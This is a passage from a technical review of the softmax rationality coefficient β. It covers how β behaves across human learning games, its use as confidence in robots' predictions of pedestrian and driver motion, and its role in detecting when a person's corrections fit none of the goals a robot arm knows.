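- In the button game, players learned which of three buttons went with each picture. Feedback was always accurate, but players had to remember between two and five pictures at once.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted each game with the learning model that described it best. The models for the butterfly and box games include a softmax temperature, 1/β, and the model for the button game has a different noise parameter.

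The average temperature was 0.095 in the butterfly game and 0.33 in the box game, which correspond to β values of roughly 10.5 and 3. When the learned values of two options differ by 0.2, the model predicts that a player will choose the better one 89% of the time in the butterfly game and 65% of the time in the box game. The same people played both games on the same day. Fitted parameter values differed more between games than between players within a game. Noise was highest in the box game, but a low β there may reflect a sensible strategy, because the coin kept moving and players had good reason to try the box that had been losing.

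Players' noise levels relative to one another were more consistent across games. After adjusting for age, a player whose noise was one standard deviation above average in the butterfly game was 0.28 standard deviations above average in the box game and 0.19 in the button game. Between the box and button games, which had the least in common, the figure was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

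Weak agreement between games could result from imprecise estimates. Eckstein and colleagues tested this by simulating players who used identical parameters in every game, then fitting the simulated choices in the same way. In two of the three pairs of games, the human players' estimates agreed less than the simulated players' did. In the third pair, the butterfly and button games, imprecise estimation could explain why the agreement was no stronger.

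Noise also fell with age in a similar way in all three games, levelling off towards adulthood, as other studies of development have found. Noisier players tended to give more wrong answers, miss more trials and respond more slowly. The parameter therefore seems to reflect something about the person, since it improves as children grow up and tracks whether someone is paying attention. But it is not a pure measure of one faculty, because a player's noise in the butterfly game was also related to how persistently she repeated choices in the box game and how quickly she learned from failure there. The comparison covers tasks and ages but does not test the predictions about stakes and time pressure.

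### Noise in learning

A fit of this kind usually assumes that players update their estimates exactly and that all the randomness enters when they choose. Suppose a player's memory is imprecise but she always picks the box she remembers as better. The left box is better by 0.2 according to the exact calculation, but the difference she remembers has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. She therefore picks the left box 84% of the time. A researcher who assumed exact learning would estimate her β at about 8.3, even though she never chose the worse box by her own estimates.

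Long sequences of choices can separate the two kinds of noise, because a slip of the finger has no effect on what the player remembers, while an error in updating stays in her estimate and influences her next few choices. In two experiments involving 59 people, neuroscientists included both kinds in models of reward learning with shifting payoffs, and learning noise accounted for most of the choices that failed to maximise expected value. When players saw only the outcome of the option they had picked, the data supported both kinds of noise. When they saw the outcomes of both options, and so had no need to explore, the best model had noisy learning and no softmax. In that condition, the modest β recorded by earlier fits came from imprecise learning, and players always chose the option they estimated to be best.

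The two kinds of noise can change in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* compares three versions of a learning task, and in one of them participants chose more variably while learning more precisely. It also simulates players with and without each kind of noise to measure how much that noise reduces reward, and tests whether people had adjusted each kind according to the reduction. A single β fitted to the same choices would combine the two changes and might differ little between versions of the task.

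Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, report that moderate noise in the computations of artificial neural networks helped the networks cope with uncertain conditions they had not been trained for. So more noise does not always mean a worse decision-maker, even when all of it arises inside the agent.

The trait hypothesis holds only in a limited form. Some people are more consistent than others across similar tasks, and consistency improves through childhood. But a person's β in one task is a poor guide to its value in another, so a robot that had measured the walker's β in an empty corridor could not count on the same number in a room with a spill. Likewise, a developer who scores a labeller's reliability on one kind of question can't assume the score holds for another. Even where the variation comes from the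 person, β̂ alone doesn't show whether she slipped, explored or misremembered. This matters because someone who misremembers needs better information, while someone who slips needs a chance to correct her choice.

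## The coefficient as confidence in a prediction of human motion

When a robot cannot reuse a walker's β from an empty corridor in a room with a spill, it can estimate β again as she crosses the room. Fisac and colleagues proposed this in 2018. They treated the estimate as a guide to how far the robot should rely on its prediction of her path, rather than as a fact about her.

### The argument

The first premise is that every model of a person leaves something out. The robot may not have detected the spill, or its list of goals may not include the window that people in this room also walk to. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues write in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, the journal version of the work, that "no model is ever perfect". The robot also can't rebuild its model during the walk, because a few seconds of one person's movement are too little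 data to fit a richer model without overfitting.

The second premise is that purposeful behaviour looks random when the model omits the reason for it. The walker who curves round the spill has a good reason for every step, but the softmax model has no term for that reason, so it can represent steps with a low modelled value only as chance.

β tracks this appearance. As with the flawless walker on wet days, it falls when she gives up modelled reward to avoid something the model ignores. Fisac and colleagues conclude that β can serve as a running measure of how well the model predicts her.

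β can stay high despite an omission in the model. If she is heading for a window directly behind the door, each step towards the window is also a step towards the door. The model's predictions stay correct, and β stays high, until she walks past the door. β is therefore a fair guide to how well the model is predicting now, but not to whether it is about to fail.

The robot should keep away from a walker whose path is hard to predict, whether or not she is rational. A distracted walker and one avoiding a spill are both hard to predict from the position of the door. If the robot only has to avoid collisions, then up to a point it doesn't matter whether β measures the walker's rationality or confidence in the model.

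### From a step to a flight plan

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. After every step, it updates these probabilities with the same Bayesian rule that other systems use for goals.

Suppose β can be only 0.05 or 10, each with a probability of 50%. The door is five metres ahead, and the walker can take a one-metre step in any of eight evenly spaced directions. A first step straight ahead has a probability of 94% at β = 10 and 13% at β = 0.05, so it raises the probability of β = 10 to 88%. A first step at 45 degrees has a probability of 2.8% at β = 10 and 13% at β = 0.05, so it raises the probability of β = 0.05 to 82%.

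Without a further adjustment, the estimate would be slow to change after a long straight walk. Suppose every step carries the same odds as the first. After ten straight steps, the odds for β = 10 would be hundreds of millions to one, and it would take 13 diagonal steps to overturn them. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities part of the way back to an even split after each observation, which gives old steps less weight than recent ones. If the probabilities moved 5% of the way back each time, β = 0.05 would reach 77% after the third diagonal step.

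To predict her path, the robot calculates the probability of each position she could be in after each future step, averaging over β. Most of the probability lies in a narrow band leading to the door when a high β is likely, but it spreads over a patch around her current position when a low β is likely.

The planner then looks for a route for the quadcopter. An earlier method, FaSTrack, gives a limit on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path. For each moment of a candidate route, the planner adds up the probabilities of all the positions where the walker could collide with the quadcopter if it strayed up to that limit. It rejects the route if the total exceeds 1% at any moment.

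This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. A route with ten moments of 0.9% risk would pass, although its overall risk could be from 0.9% to about 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation tends to underestimate the risk. They rely on the robot's constant replanning to correct a route before the danger arrives.

### The test on recorded walks

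Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. In the first, people walked straight to a goal that the robot's model included. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that the model omitted. In the third, they walked to two goals that the model included and then back to the start, which it did not include as a goal.

A simulated quadcopter then flew through each recorded walk three times, once with an inferred β and once each with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10. The results for the inferred β, compared with the two fixed values, were:

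| Setting | Closest distance to the walker | Quadcopter's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | similar | similar |
| Spill missing from the model | larger | shorter |
| Goal missing from the model | similar | several seconds shorter |

Inferring β kept the quadcopter farther from people only when there was a spill, but it saved time in both settings where the model was incomplete. It did no harm when the model was complete.

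The people were recorded with no quadcopter present, so the test could not measure how they and the quadcopter would influence each other. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but as a demonstration. The fixed values in the test were also extremes, so it does not show how much of the gain a sensible intermediate value, such as 1, would have achieved.

In the spill setting, the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one with an inferred β. This is surprising because the quadcopter with the fixed β of 0.05 made little use of the assumption that people walk to the door, so it should have been the most careful of the three.

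### How long detection takes

An adaptive β helps only if it falls in time. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan et al., 2021) calculates the shortest possible detection time for a simplified predictor that allows only β = 0 and β = 1. A simulated pedestrian walks through a bookstore at 0.6 m/s, and the robot's model assumes she wants to reach the door. The robot observes her about every 0.45 seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues searched for the movements that would raise the probability of β = 0 to 90% soonest.

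When the robot started with equal probability on each value of β, the shortest detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where she started. She would cover between 0.5 and 1.6 metres in that time. Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where she could walk directly away from it. It was slow in a cramped corner, because every path free of obstacles could also have led to the door. It also took longer when the robot started with a high probability on β = 1.

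These times are lower limits, because real people do not choose their steps to expose a faulty model. Bajcsy and colleagues advise designers to make robots replan faster than the shortest detection time and act more cautiously in tight spaces.

Regaining confidence can take longer. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy et al., 2019) gives an example in which a person walks almost straight, but the robot starts with a 90% probability that her heading is random. If she keeps exactly to the line, the robot takes 3.2 seconds to reach a 90% probability that she is walking straight. In the slowest case, where she holds a course 15 degrees off the line, it takes 11.2 seconds. A robot that starts with the wrong assumption may therefore stay far away from a predictable person for most of her walk.

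### A measure based on wasted effort

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, arrived at an adjustable β separately, through work on goal recognition, in which an observer works out which of several goals an agent is pursuing. They call behaviour irrational when it is inefficient for every goal on the list. The agent may be drunk or deceptive, but it may also be responding to something the observer did not anticipate, as the walker with the spill is.

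The rationality measure uses two costs for each goal: the lowest cost of reaching it from the start, and the lowest cost of reaching it by a route that includes everything the agent has done so far. The measure is the first cost divided by the second, for whichever goal gives the highest ratio. If the door is 7 metres away and the walker's curved path makes the trip 8 metres, she scores 0.875, provided no other goal gives a higher ratio. Raising this score to a power gives β, and a higher power makes β drop faster as the score falls. With a power of 2, her β is 0.77. The probability of each goal is then proportional to exp(−β × the cost her behaviour adds for that goal).

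The adjustment corrects a strange feature of an earlier formula by Ramirez and Geffner. Masters and Sardina prove that the earlier formula always raises the probability of its leading goal when an agent wastes the same effort for every goal. In their example, an agent sets off on the best path to one of three goals and then keeps circling back to the same square. With β fixed at 0.1, the earlier formula gives that goal a probability of 42% on the agent's first visit to the square and 48% on the tenth. Masters and Sardina's own formula, with a power of 2, gives it 98% on the first visit, 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally likely.

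This calculation keeps counting wasted effort, so the measure can't rise again during a trip. Fisac and colleagues' method gradually discounts old evidence, so a walker who has passed the spill soon becomes predictable again. Masters and Sardina's ratio doesn't depend on the unit of cost, but their β then multiplies a difference in cost, so switching from metres to centimetres would still change the probabilities of the goals.

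### Random steps are not ignorance

Using a low β to represent doubt about the model has a more basic problem. At β = 0, the walker takes every step at random under the model, which is still a definite forecast of where she will be and is often wrong.

A random walker taking one-metre steps is typically about 4 metres from the starting point after 16 steps, because the turns tend to cancel out and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A person heading straight for a goal that the robot doesn't know about is 16 metres away by then. The random-walk model gives a probability of about 2% to distances above 8 metres, and less than one in a million to distances above 15. It therefore practically rules out the purposeful behaviour that a low β is supposed to allow for.

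The 1% threshold can also fail when the forecast spreads the probability over too large an area. Suppose the planner counts a collision as possible when the walker is inside a square half a metre wide around the quadcopter. In a large open space, from about the eighth random step onwards, no such square has more than a 1% chance of containing her. From then on, the planner would accept any position, including the one where she is most likely to be.

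A similar effect may explain why the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than expected, since it predicted they would stay near where they were. Fisac and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the thin spread is less likely to matter in their room, which was under four metres across.

A reasonable defence of the method is that the robot never relies on its prediction of the sixteenth step. It makes a new prediction from the walker's current position each time it observes her, and over a few steps the two kinds of walker differ little in how far they get. After two steps the random walker is typically 1.4 metres away and the purposeful one 2 metres. With eight equally likely directions, the random walker has a 1.6% chance of taking two steps in a given direction, which is above the planner's threshold, and a 0.2% chance of taking three, which is below it.

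The defence therefore works for about two seconds at walking pace. In that time the quadcopter, which flies at up to 0.25 m/s, can move half a metre. The test counted a collision only within a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person. A car travelling at 21 m/s cannot stop in two seconds if it brakes at 10 m/s².

### Ruling out only the unlikely actions

Another answer, from Bansal and colleagues, is to use the model only to rule out actions whose probability falls below a threshold. Their predictor treats all remaining actions as equally possible, and the robot avoids every position the person could reach through any sequence of them. This approach borrows from robust control, a branch of engineering that plans for the worst case within stated limits. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) develops the same approach.

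Because the predictor doesn't multiply the probabilities of successive steps, a long straight walk stays in the predicted region if each step's probability passes the threshold. If each of eight directions has a probability of 12.5% and the threshold is 10%, the region reaches 16 metres out after 16 steps.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a model that included two possible goals, while the person walked straight to a third goal midway between them. In simulation, an ordinary Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the positions ahead of her, and the robot collided with her. The robot passed her safely when it used the new predictor, and a hardware test with a small wheeled robot confirmed the results. The ordinary predictor used a fixed spread of headings, so the collision doesn't show that a predictor with an adaptive β would have failed.

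The method's guarantee still depends on the model, because it requires every action the person is at all likely to take to pass the threshold under the robot's current beliefs about her goal. A model with only two goals, both ahead of her, would rule out her actual steps if she turned around and walked to a goal behind her. Lowering the threshold enough to include those steps expands the predicted region to nearly everywhere she could physically reach. In an example in Bajcsy's *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that plans for that worst case has to leave the room.

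Inferring confidence can help a robot decide when such caution is necessary. Bajcsy also describes a robot car merging into a roundabout. While the other driver behaves as the model predicts, the car guards against a reduced set of dangerous situations. When she departs from the model, confidence falls and the car plans for the worst case by guarding against the full set again, instead of predicting that she will drive at random.

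### Drivers that a neural network mispredicts

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* combines an adaptive β with a region of reachable positions. It uses Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve around a most likely value. The method divides the variance of that curve by β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at the lowest value, 0.03, the curve is nearly six times as wide. β is no longer connected to reward in this version, so a low value can't mean that the driver is failing to get what she wants.

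The system cuts off the ends of each curve and computes every position the driver could reach over three seconds with the remaining steering and acceleration. Recomputing these positions from scratch whenever β changes would take too long, so a second network, trained in advance, gives them for any range of controls. Checking for a collision then takes about 0.004 seconds.

The paper reports two cases from a set of recorded traffic scenes, with a simulated robot car approaching a junction at 21 m/s. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the adaptive β, the car detected a possible collision 52.46 metres before the stop line and braked gently to a halt. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10.49 metres before the line, too late to stop, since stopping from that speed takes about 22 metres even under its hardest braking. It hit the other vehicle in the junction.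 In the other case, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars around her wait. The car detected the possible collision at 47.8 metres with the adaptive β and at 5.83 metres without it, and again avoided a crash only with the adaptive β.

Two cases can show that the mechanism works but not how often it helps. The paper chose them because such manoeuvres are rare in the data and the network was likely to predict them badly, and it tuned the lowest β by hand on the same two scenes. The system also keeps only the central 7.5% of the probability curve for each control. At β = 0.03, the range that contains 7.5% of the widened curve contains about 41% of the original one. A narrow range is partly justified, because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme allowed steering for all three seconds. But even at the lowest confidence, the safety check excludes many individual actions that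 the network's original prediction included.

### Faster predictions in a room full of people

The method of Fisac and colleagues takes a lot of computation because it tracks the probability of every position at every future step. Lu and colleagues, who mention both readings of β, simulate 8,192 walkers instead. Each walker draws a β and a goal from the robot's current beliefs and moves according to the softmax model. A graphics processor moves the walkers in parallel and predicts ten steps ahead for one person in about 0.008 seconds. That is 300 times as fast as a basic version on an ordinary processor and about 29 times as fast as an optimised version on the same processor.

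The speed also allows shorter time steps, which Lu and colleagues consider an advantage because the robot can respond to subtler changes. But shorter steps make the random-walk problem worse, because a simulated walker with β = 0 picks a new direction at every step, and turning more often means getting less far. At 1.42 m/s, a person with a goal covers about 4.3 metres in three seconds. A random walker at the same speed typically gets 1.7 metres away if it turns every half second, and 0.8 metres if it turns every tenth of a second.

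Lu and colleagues tested the system on a real robot moving at up to 1.1 m/s among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. They did not compare it with a fixed β. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. They fixed this by improving the model of the person, removing fast walking from the options when the camera detected someone standing still. Adjusting β could not have fixed this, because β changes how strongly the model favours high-value actions but not which actions are available.

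They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. People often changed course in response to the robot, but Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores it. Someone who steps aside for a robot leaves the modelled path to her goal, so the robot's approach can lower the β it infers for her.

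## The coefficient as a sign that no known goal fits

A robot that only has to stay out of a walker's way can correct its prediction after it fails, but a misreading lasts longer when a person is teaching the robot, because her movements determine what it will try to do from then on. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) extended the adjustable β to teaching. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a woman, and she pushes the arm away. The robot has no term for its distance from people, but it does have one for its distance from the table. Her push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry the cup lower.

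### Which goal, and whether any goal

In the earlier example, a push had a probability of 2% under one objective and 1% under another, and the robot became two-thirds sure of the first because it compared the two objectives only with each other. If β is unknown too, the robot also has to compare them with the possibility that β = 0, where no objective has any influence and every push is equally likely.

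Suppose the woman could have made any of 20 pushes, so that each has a probability of 5% at β = 0. The robot starts by giving equal probability to the two objectives and to two values of β, 0 and the higher value that produced the 2% and the 1%. After her push, the probability that β = 0 rises to 77%, and the probability of the first objective is 54% instead of 67%. The 77% is a strong indication that neither objective explains the push.

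In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues call β "situational confidence" when the robot infers it together with the objective. It is a separate quantity from the robot's belief about which objective is right:

| Belief over the known goals | Situational confidence | What the robot has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one | High | One known goal explains the input well |
| Spread out | High | Several known goals explain it well |
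| Concentrated on one | Low | One known goal explains it badly, and the others are worse |
| Spread out | Low | All the known goals explain it about equally badly |

A robot that looked only at its belief would trust a concentrated belief in both cases. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which belief is high but confidence is low. An operator steered a simulated arm with a keyboard, and the robot helped her towards whichever goal it inferred. The robot's model included only two goals, and the arm followed the best path to a third. The robot's belief in one of the known goals soon rose to almost 1, because the other explained the path even worse. The fitted coefficient stayed low for both known goals.

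Zurek and colleagues compute that coefficient separately for each goal:

β̂ = t × k / (2 × extra cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in each action. The extra cost is the operator's cost so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing the trip from the current position, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole trip from the start. Unlike Masters and Sardina's measure, this one can rise again during a trip, because it depends on the extra cost per time step.

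### Confidence from demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person takes hold of the arm and guides it through the whole task. Bobu and colleagues describe each movement x by a list of features, Φ(x), and each objective by a list of weights, θ. The cost of a movement is θ·Φ(x), the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Cost is negative reward, so the softmax formula becomes

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β × θ·Φ(x′))

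Bobu and colleagues fix the scale by considering only weights of length 1, which makes the values of β comparable between objectives. The values still depend on the units of the features, and the researchers suggest using a few simulated movements to decide which values count as low.

The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's closeness to a laptop. Each feature's weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 19 different objectives after rescaling the weight vector to length 1. With nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, there were 171 combinations, all equally probable at the start.

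Bobu and colleagues could not add up the costs of every possible movement, so they summed over 1,500 movements instead, each the best for some randomly chosen objective. They admit that this choice has no theoretical justification. The choice also affects what counts as a poor fit. If a demonstration costs more than the average of the 1,500 under a given objective, the best-fitting β for that objective is the lowest available.

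Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to a table. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. After one of these demonstrations, the robot's belief peaked at β = 100, the top of the range.

The other two demonstrations came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 raised the probability the robot assigned to the correct weights, but the peak value of β fell by a factor of about 100, to about 1. The fitted coefficient depends on the average shortfall, so two poor demonstrations can outweigh ten good ones. β fell even though the robot's model already included the relevant feature. The rationality reading describes this drop better than the model-confidence reading does, because the two people had failed to do what they were trying to do.

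In another test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature. Its belief spread over all 19 objectives and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to those values.

### Confidence from a push

A person can also correct the robot by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to respond within moments and has no time to consider every combination of θ and β, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β without reference to θ.

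The robot first calculates how the push, u, would bend its planned path and which feature values would result. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person wants to keep both the path's cost and her own effort low, so her total cost is θ·Φ + λ‖u‖², where θ·Φ is the path's cost, ‖u‖ is the size of the push and λ is the weight on effort. They also assume that she first chooses the feature values and then looks for an easy push that produces them.

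All the pushes that produce the same feature values have the same θ·Φ, so this term cancels and only effort remains:

P(u | β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖u′‖²) du′

The integral runs over every push u′ with the same modelled effect as u. Let u* be the smallest of these pushes. Approximating the integral with a bell curve around u* gives

log P(u | β) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

where k is again the number of dimensions of the action. The slope of this expression with respect to β is −λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β). Setting it to zero gives the estimate:

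β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The bracket in the denominator is the effort that the push wasted if it was meant to change the features the robot knows about. Suppose that a push has three components, λ is 1 and the robot knows only about height. A woman pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 0.5 sideways. A push of 3 straight down would have changed the height just as much, so she wasted 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, and β̂ is 6. If she pushes with 3 downwards and 4 sideways, she wastes 25 − 9 = 16, and β̂ is about 0.09. This low value is a reason to suspect that she was trying to change something other than the height.

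The formula has two side effects. First, a firm push gets a lower β̂ than a gentle one at the same angle. If she doubles the force of her first push, the wasted effort quadruples and β̂ drops to 1.5. Second, if she pushes diagonally to change two known features at once, the push looks wasteful for each of them, because Bobu and colleagues compute β̂ separately for each feature. They do this because people tend to change several features by accident.

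### How the estimate scales the learning

β̂ does not by itself say whether the robot should learn from a push. Bobu and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable, E, which is 1 if some known objective explains the push and 0 if none does. They collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew the value of E for each one. They then fitted one curve to the β̂ values of the explainable pushes and another to those of the unexplainable pushes.

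For a new push, the robot compares the two curves at the observed β̂. If that value is three times as common among explainable pushes as among the others, and the robot initially gave E = 1 a probability of 50%, the new probability is 75%. Comparing the curves also gives the robot a standard for what counts as a low β̂. The choice of λ doesn't matter, because changing it rescales the old and new values of β̂ in the same way.

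The robot then updates its weights:

new θ = old θ − α × w × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step, and w is a number between 0 and 1. The robot learns fully from every push when w = 1, as under the older rule, and leaves the weights unchanged when w = 0. The value of w rises with the probability that E = 1, but it also depends on how well each value of E predicts the change in the features. If E = 0, the model treats the change as random scatter around the planned path, and the designer has to choose the width of the scatter. If the scatter is very wide or very narrow, w approaches 1. Bobu and colleagues had to calibrate the width by hand.

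### The tests with pushes

In the data that Bobu and colleagues used for the curves, β̂ was higher on average for explainable corrections (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). Twelve people had each corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from them or its angle, and the researchers varied which of these features the robot knew about. The F value implies that explainability accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, once other factors are set aside. This estimate is rough because β̂ is calculated by dividing by the wasted effort, which produces a few very large values. Unexplainable corrections had a β̂ close to 0, while explainable ones covered a wide range, so a high β̂ is more informative about a single correction than a low one.

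Twelve people also took part in a live study, in which the arm either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. They corrected it while it learned, sometimes with the relevant feature in its model and sometimes without. Each person worked with a robot that learned fully from every push and with one that used β̂. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the robot took:

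| Corrections | Effect of using β̂ on regret | Effect on how far the weights wandered |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainable | lower (p = 0.001) | less (p = 0.0025) |
| Explainable | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | no significant difference (p = 0.16) |

A study of 12 people could easily miss a small loss on explainable corrections. Participants said that the robot using β̂ made fewer changes they hadn't asked for, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. One would expect this from a method that stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but cannot supply the missing feature.

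The researchers also knew which features they had withheld, so they could collect examples of unexplainable pushes in advance. With a household robot, the missing feature may be one that no one has thought of. Nobody can collect examples for such a feature in advance, and pushes about it may produce different values of β̂.

The 2018 and 2020 papers report this study with the same statistics but describe it differently. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues called β the "rationality coefficient" and predicted that "detecting irrationality" would reduce unintended learning. In 2020 they credited the same reduction to "inferring situational confidence".

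### False confidence from a related feature

Bobu and colleagues also had people keep the cup away from their bodies while standing in a different place. Some of their movements also happened to keep the cup well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence in every objective. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed fairly low, with somewhat more support for the laptop objective than for the others.

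The high β accurately measured fit, because an objective about the laptop did predict those movements. A robot makes the same kind of mistake about a walker who is heading for a window behind the door, but it discovers the mistake when she passes the door. A robot that is learning an objective carries the mistake into other tasks. If the owner moves the laptop to another room, the robot no longer has a reason to keep hot coffee away from her.

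Bobu and colleagues consider the robot's inferences reasonable, since it either finds a workable objective using another feature or has low confidence. But the substitute objective works only for some positions of the laptop and the person. On the model-confidence reading, then, a high β is evidence that the known features predict behaviour in the situations observed so far, not that the robot has found the person's reason. More demonstrations help only if some of them separate the two features; twelve movements that all avoided the laptop would have made the robot more confident in the wrong objective.

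### False doubt about a feature the robot knows

The robot can also have low confidence when its model includes the right feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this adds up the distance between its hand and the table along the path, so the best movement drops straight down and then slides just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. After one such demonstration, the robot favoured several objectives, with none clearly the most likely. After all 12, it settled on the correct weights with a reasonably high β.

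If the robot had treated its early low confidence as a sign of a missing goal, it would have looked for a feature it already had. The cause of the low confidence is less clear. Bobu and colleagues say that people find this feature hard to demonstrate, which suggests human error. But they also say that the mathematical optimum may not match what people consider the best way to do the task. In that case, the demonstrations were fine, and the designer's formula represented "close to the table" poorly.

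If the formula was at fault, the low estimate of β was appropriate. The model-confidence reading fits this result only if "the model" includes how the designer wrote each feature and the assumption that people can produce the movement they want. A low β then indicates a bad fit somewhere in that model, and a missing goal is only one possible cause. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a faulty hypothesis space from a faulty observation model.

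### Hypothesis spaces that can explain anything

Giving the robot more features may supply a missing goal, but it also makes it harder to detect that one is missing. If the person has 100 possible movements and the robot knows one feature, only the movements with the most and the least of that feature can be the best under some objective. If the robot knows 99 unrelated features, every movement is the best under some choice of weights, so whatever the person does, she seems to be pursuing some objective perfectly. Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach, because the robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise.

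Joint inference offers some protection. Suppose the robot considers 100 objectives equally likely, and each has a different best movement. It also gives 50% probability to β = 0 and 50% to a β so high that the person always picks the best movement. After one movement, the probability of the high β is still 50%. A perfect chooser with an unknown objective was as likely to make that movement as someone choosing at random, so the robot has no reason to change its confidence in its model.

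A second demonstration is more informative. The probability of the high β rises to 99% if the person repeats the movement and falls to zero if she makes a different one. In a rich hypothesis space, β therefore measures whether one objective can explain several inputs together. But repeating the same task is a weak test, because a person avoiding something the robot doesn't know about will probably avoid it the same way each time. Bobu and colleagues therefore ask for many varied demonstrations.

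The formula for pushes has a similar problem. The more features a push has to match, the fewer alternatives have the same effect. If the features fully determine the push, then u* equals u, no effort is wasted and β̂ is infinite for every push. Computing β̂ for one feature at a time avoids this, but it misjudges deliberate diagonal pushes.

### Larger goal sets and separate coefficients

Inferring β along with the objective has not become standard practice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to set β, and leaves inferring β to future work.

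*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) reduces the chance that a goal is missing by building the set of goals from what a camera detects in the scene. It gives each goal a score, also called confidence, which is 0.3 times the agreement between the operator's command and the direction of the goal, plus 0.7 times exp(−distance). If the distance is in metres, an object 10 centimetres away that the operator is steering past scores 0.63, while an object a metre away that she is steering straight towards scores 0.56. This score depends heavily on where the arm is, so a high score can't show that the goal explains what she has done.

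*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one coefficient for each feature. The probability of a movement is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ), where φᵢ is the value of feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probabilities, so a person who doesn't mind where the laptop is and a person who forgot about it will give the same demonstrations.

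Merker and colleagues look for the neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations and comparing this with the variation among simulated people who either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

This method is for features that are on the robot's list but that people have taught badly, like the distance from the table. It assumes that the list contains every relevant feature, so it no longer tests whether any known goal fits. It also assumes that the features vary independently, so a laptop that happens to stand near the person could still lead to errors. A low βᵢ mainly reflects the person's attention, so the coefficient is again closer to a measure of rationality.

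Merker and colleagues tested the requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, measured as a share of the full range of rewards. Without guidance, they made it worse by 0.018. But the improvement depended on assigning a high β to the named feature. Without that weighting, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So the benefit came largely from knowing which feature people were attending to, and most participants confirmed that they had concentrated on the one the robot named.

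*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses the diagnosis to choose questions. The robot shows two movements and the person picks the better one. For each feature that the diagnosis marks as badly taught, the robot discards what the demonstrations suggested and learns the weight from the person's answers. In simulation, this improved the reward after five questions by 13% on average compared with a standard method. When the diagnosis wrongly marked a well-taught feature, however, the robot discarded useful information and started with a worse objective. A study with 12 people also found an improvement, but the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how often the robot would have diagnosed correctly from the demonstrations.

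## How a competent person can look irrational

A robot can know exactly what a person wants and still fit her behaviour badly, because the softmax model also assumes that she chose from a particular set of options and knew what each would lead to. If either assumption is false, her choices can look random even though she chose well, as happened with the walker who avoided a spill that the robot's model left out.

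Researchers can test whether a misfit comes from the model by changing one of its assumptions, keeping the reward function fixed, and seeing whether the person's choices become easier to predict. They have done this for several assumptions, mostly with simulated people or simple games.

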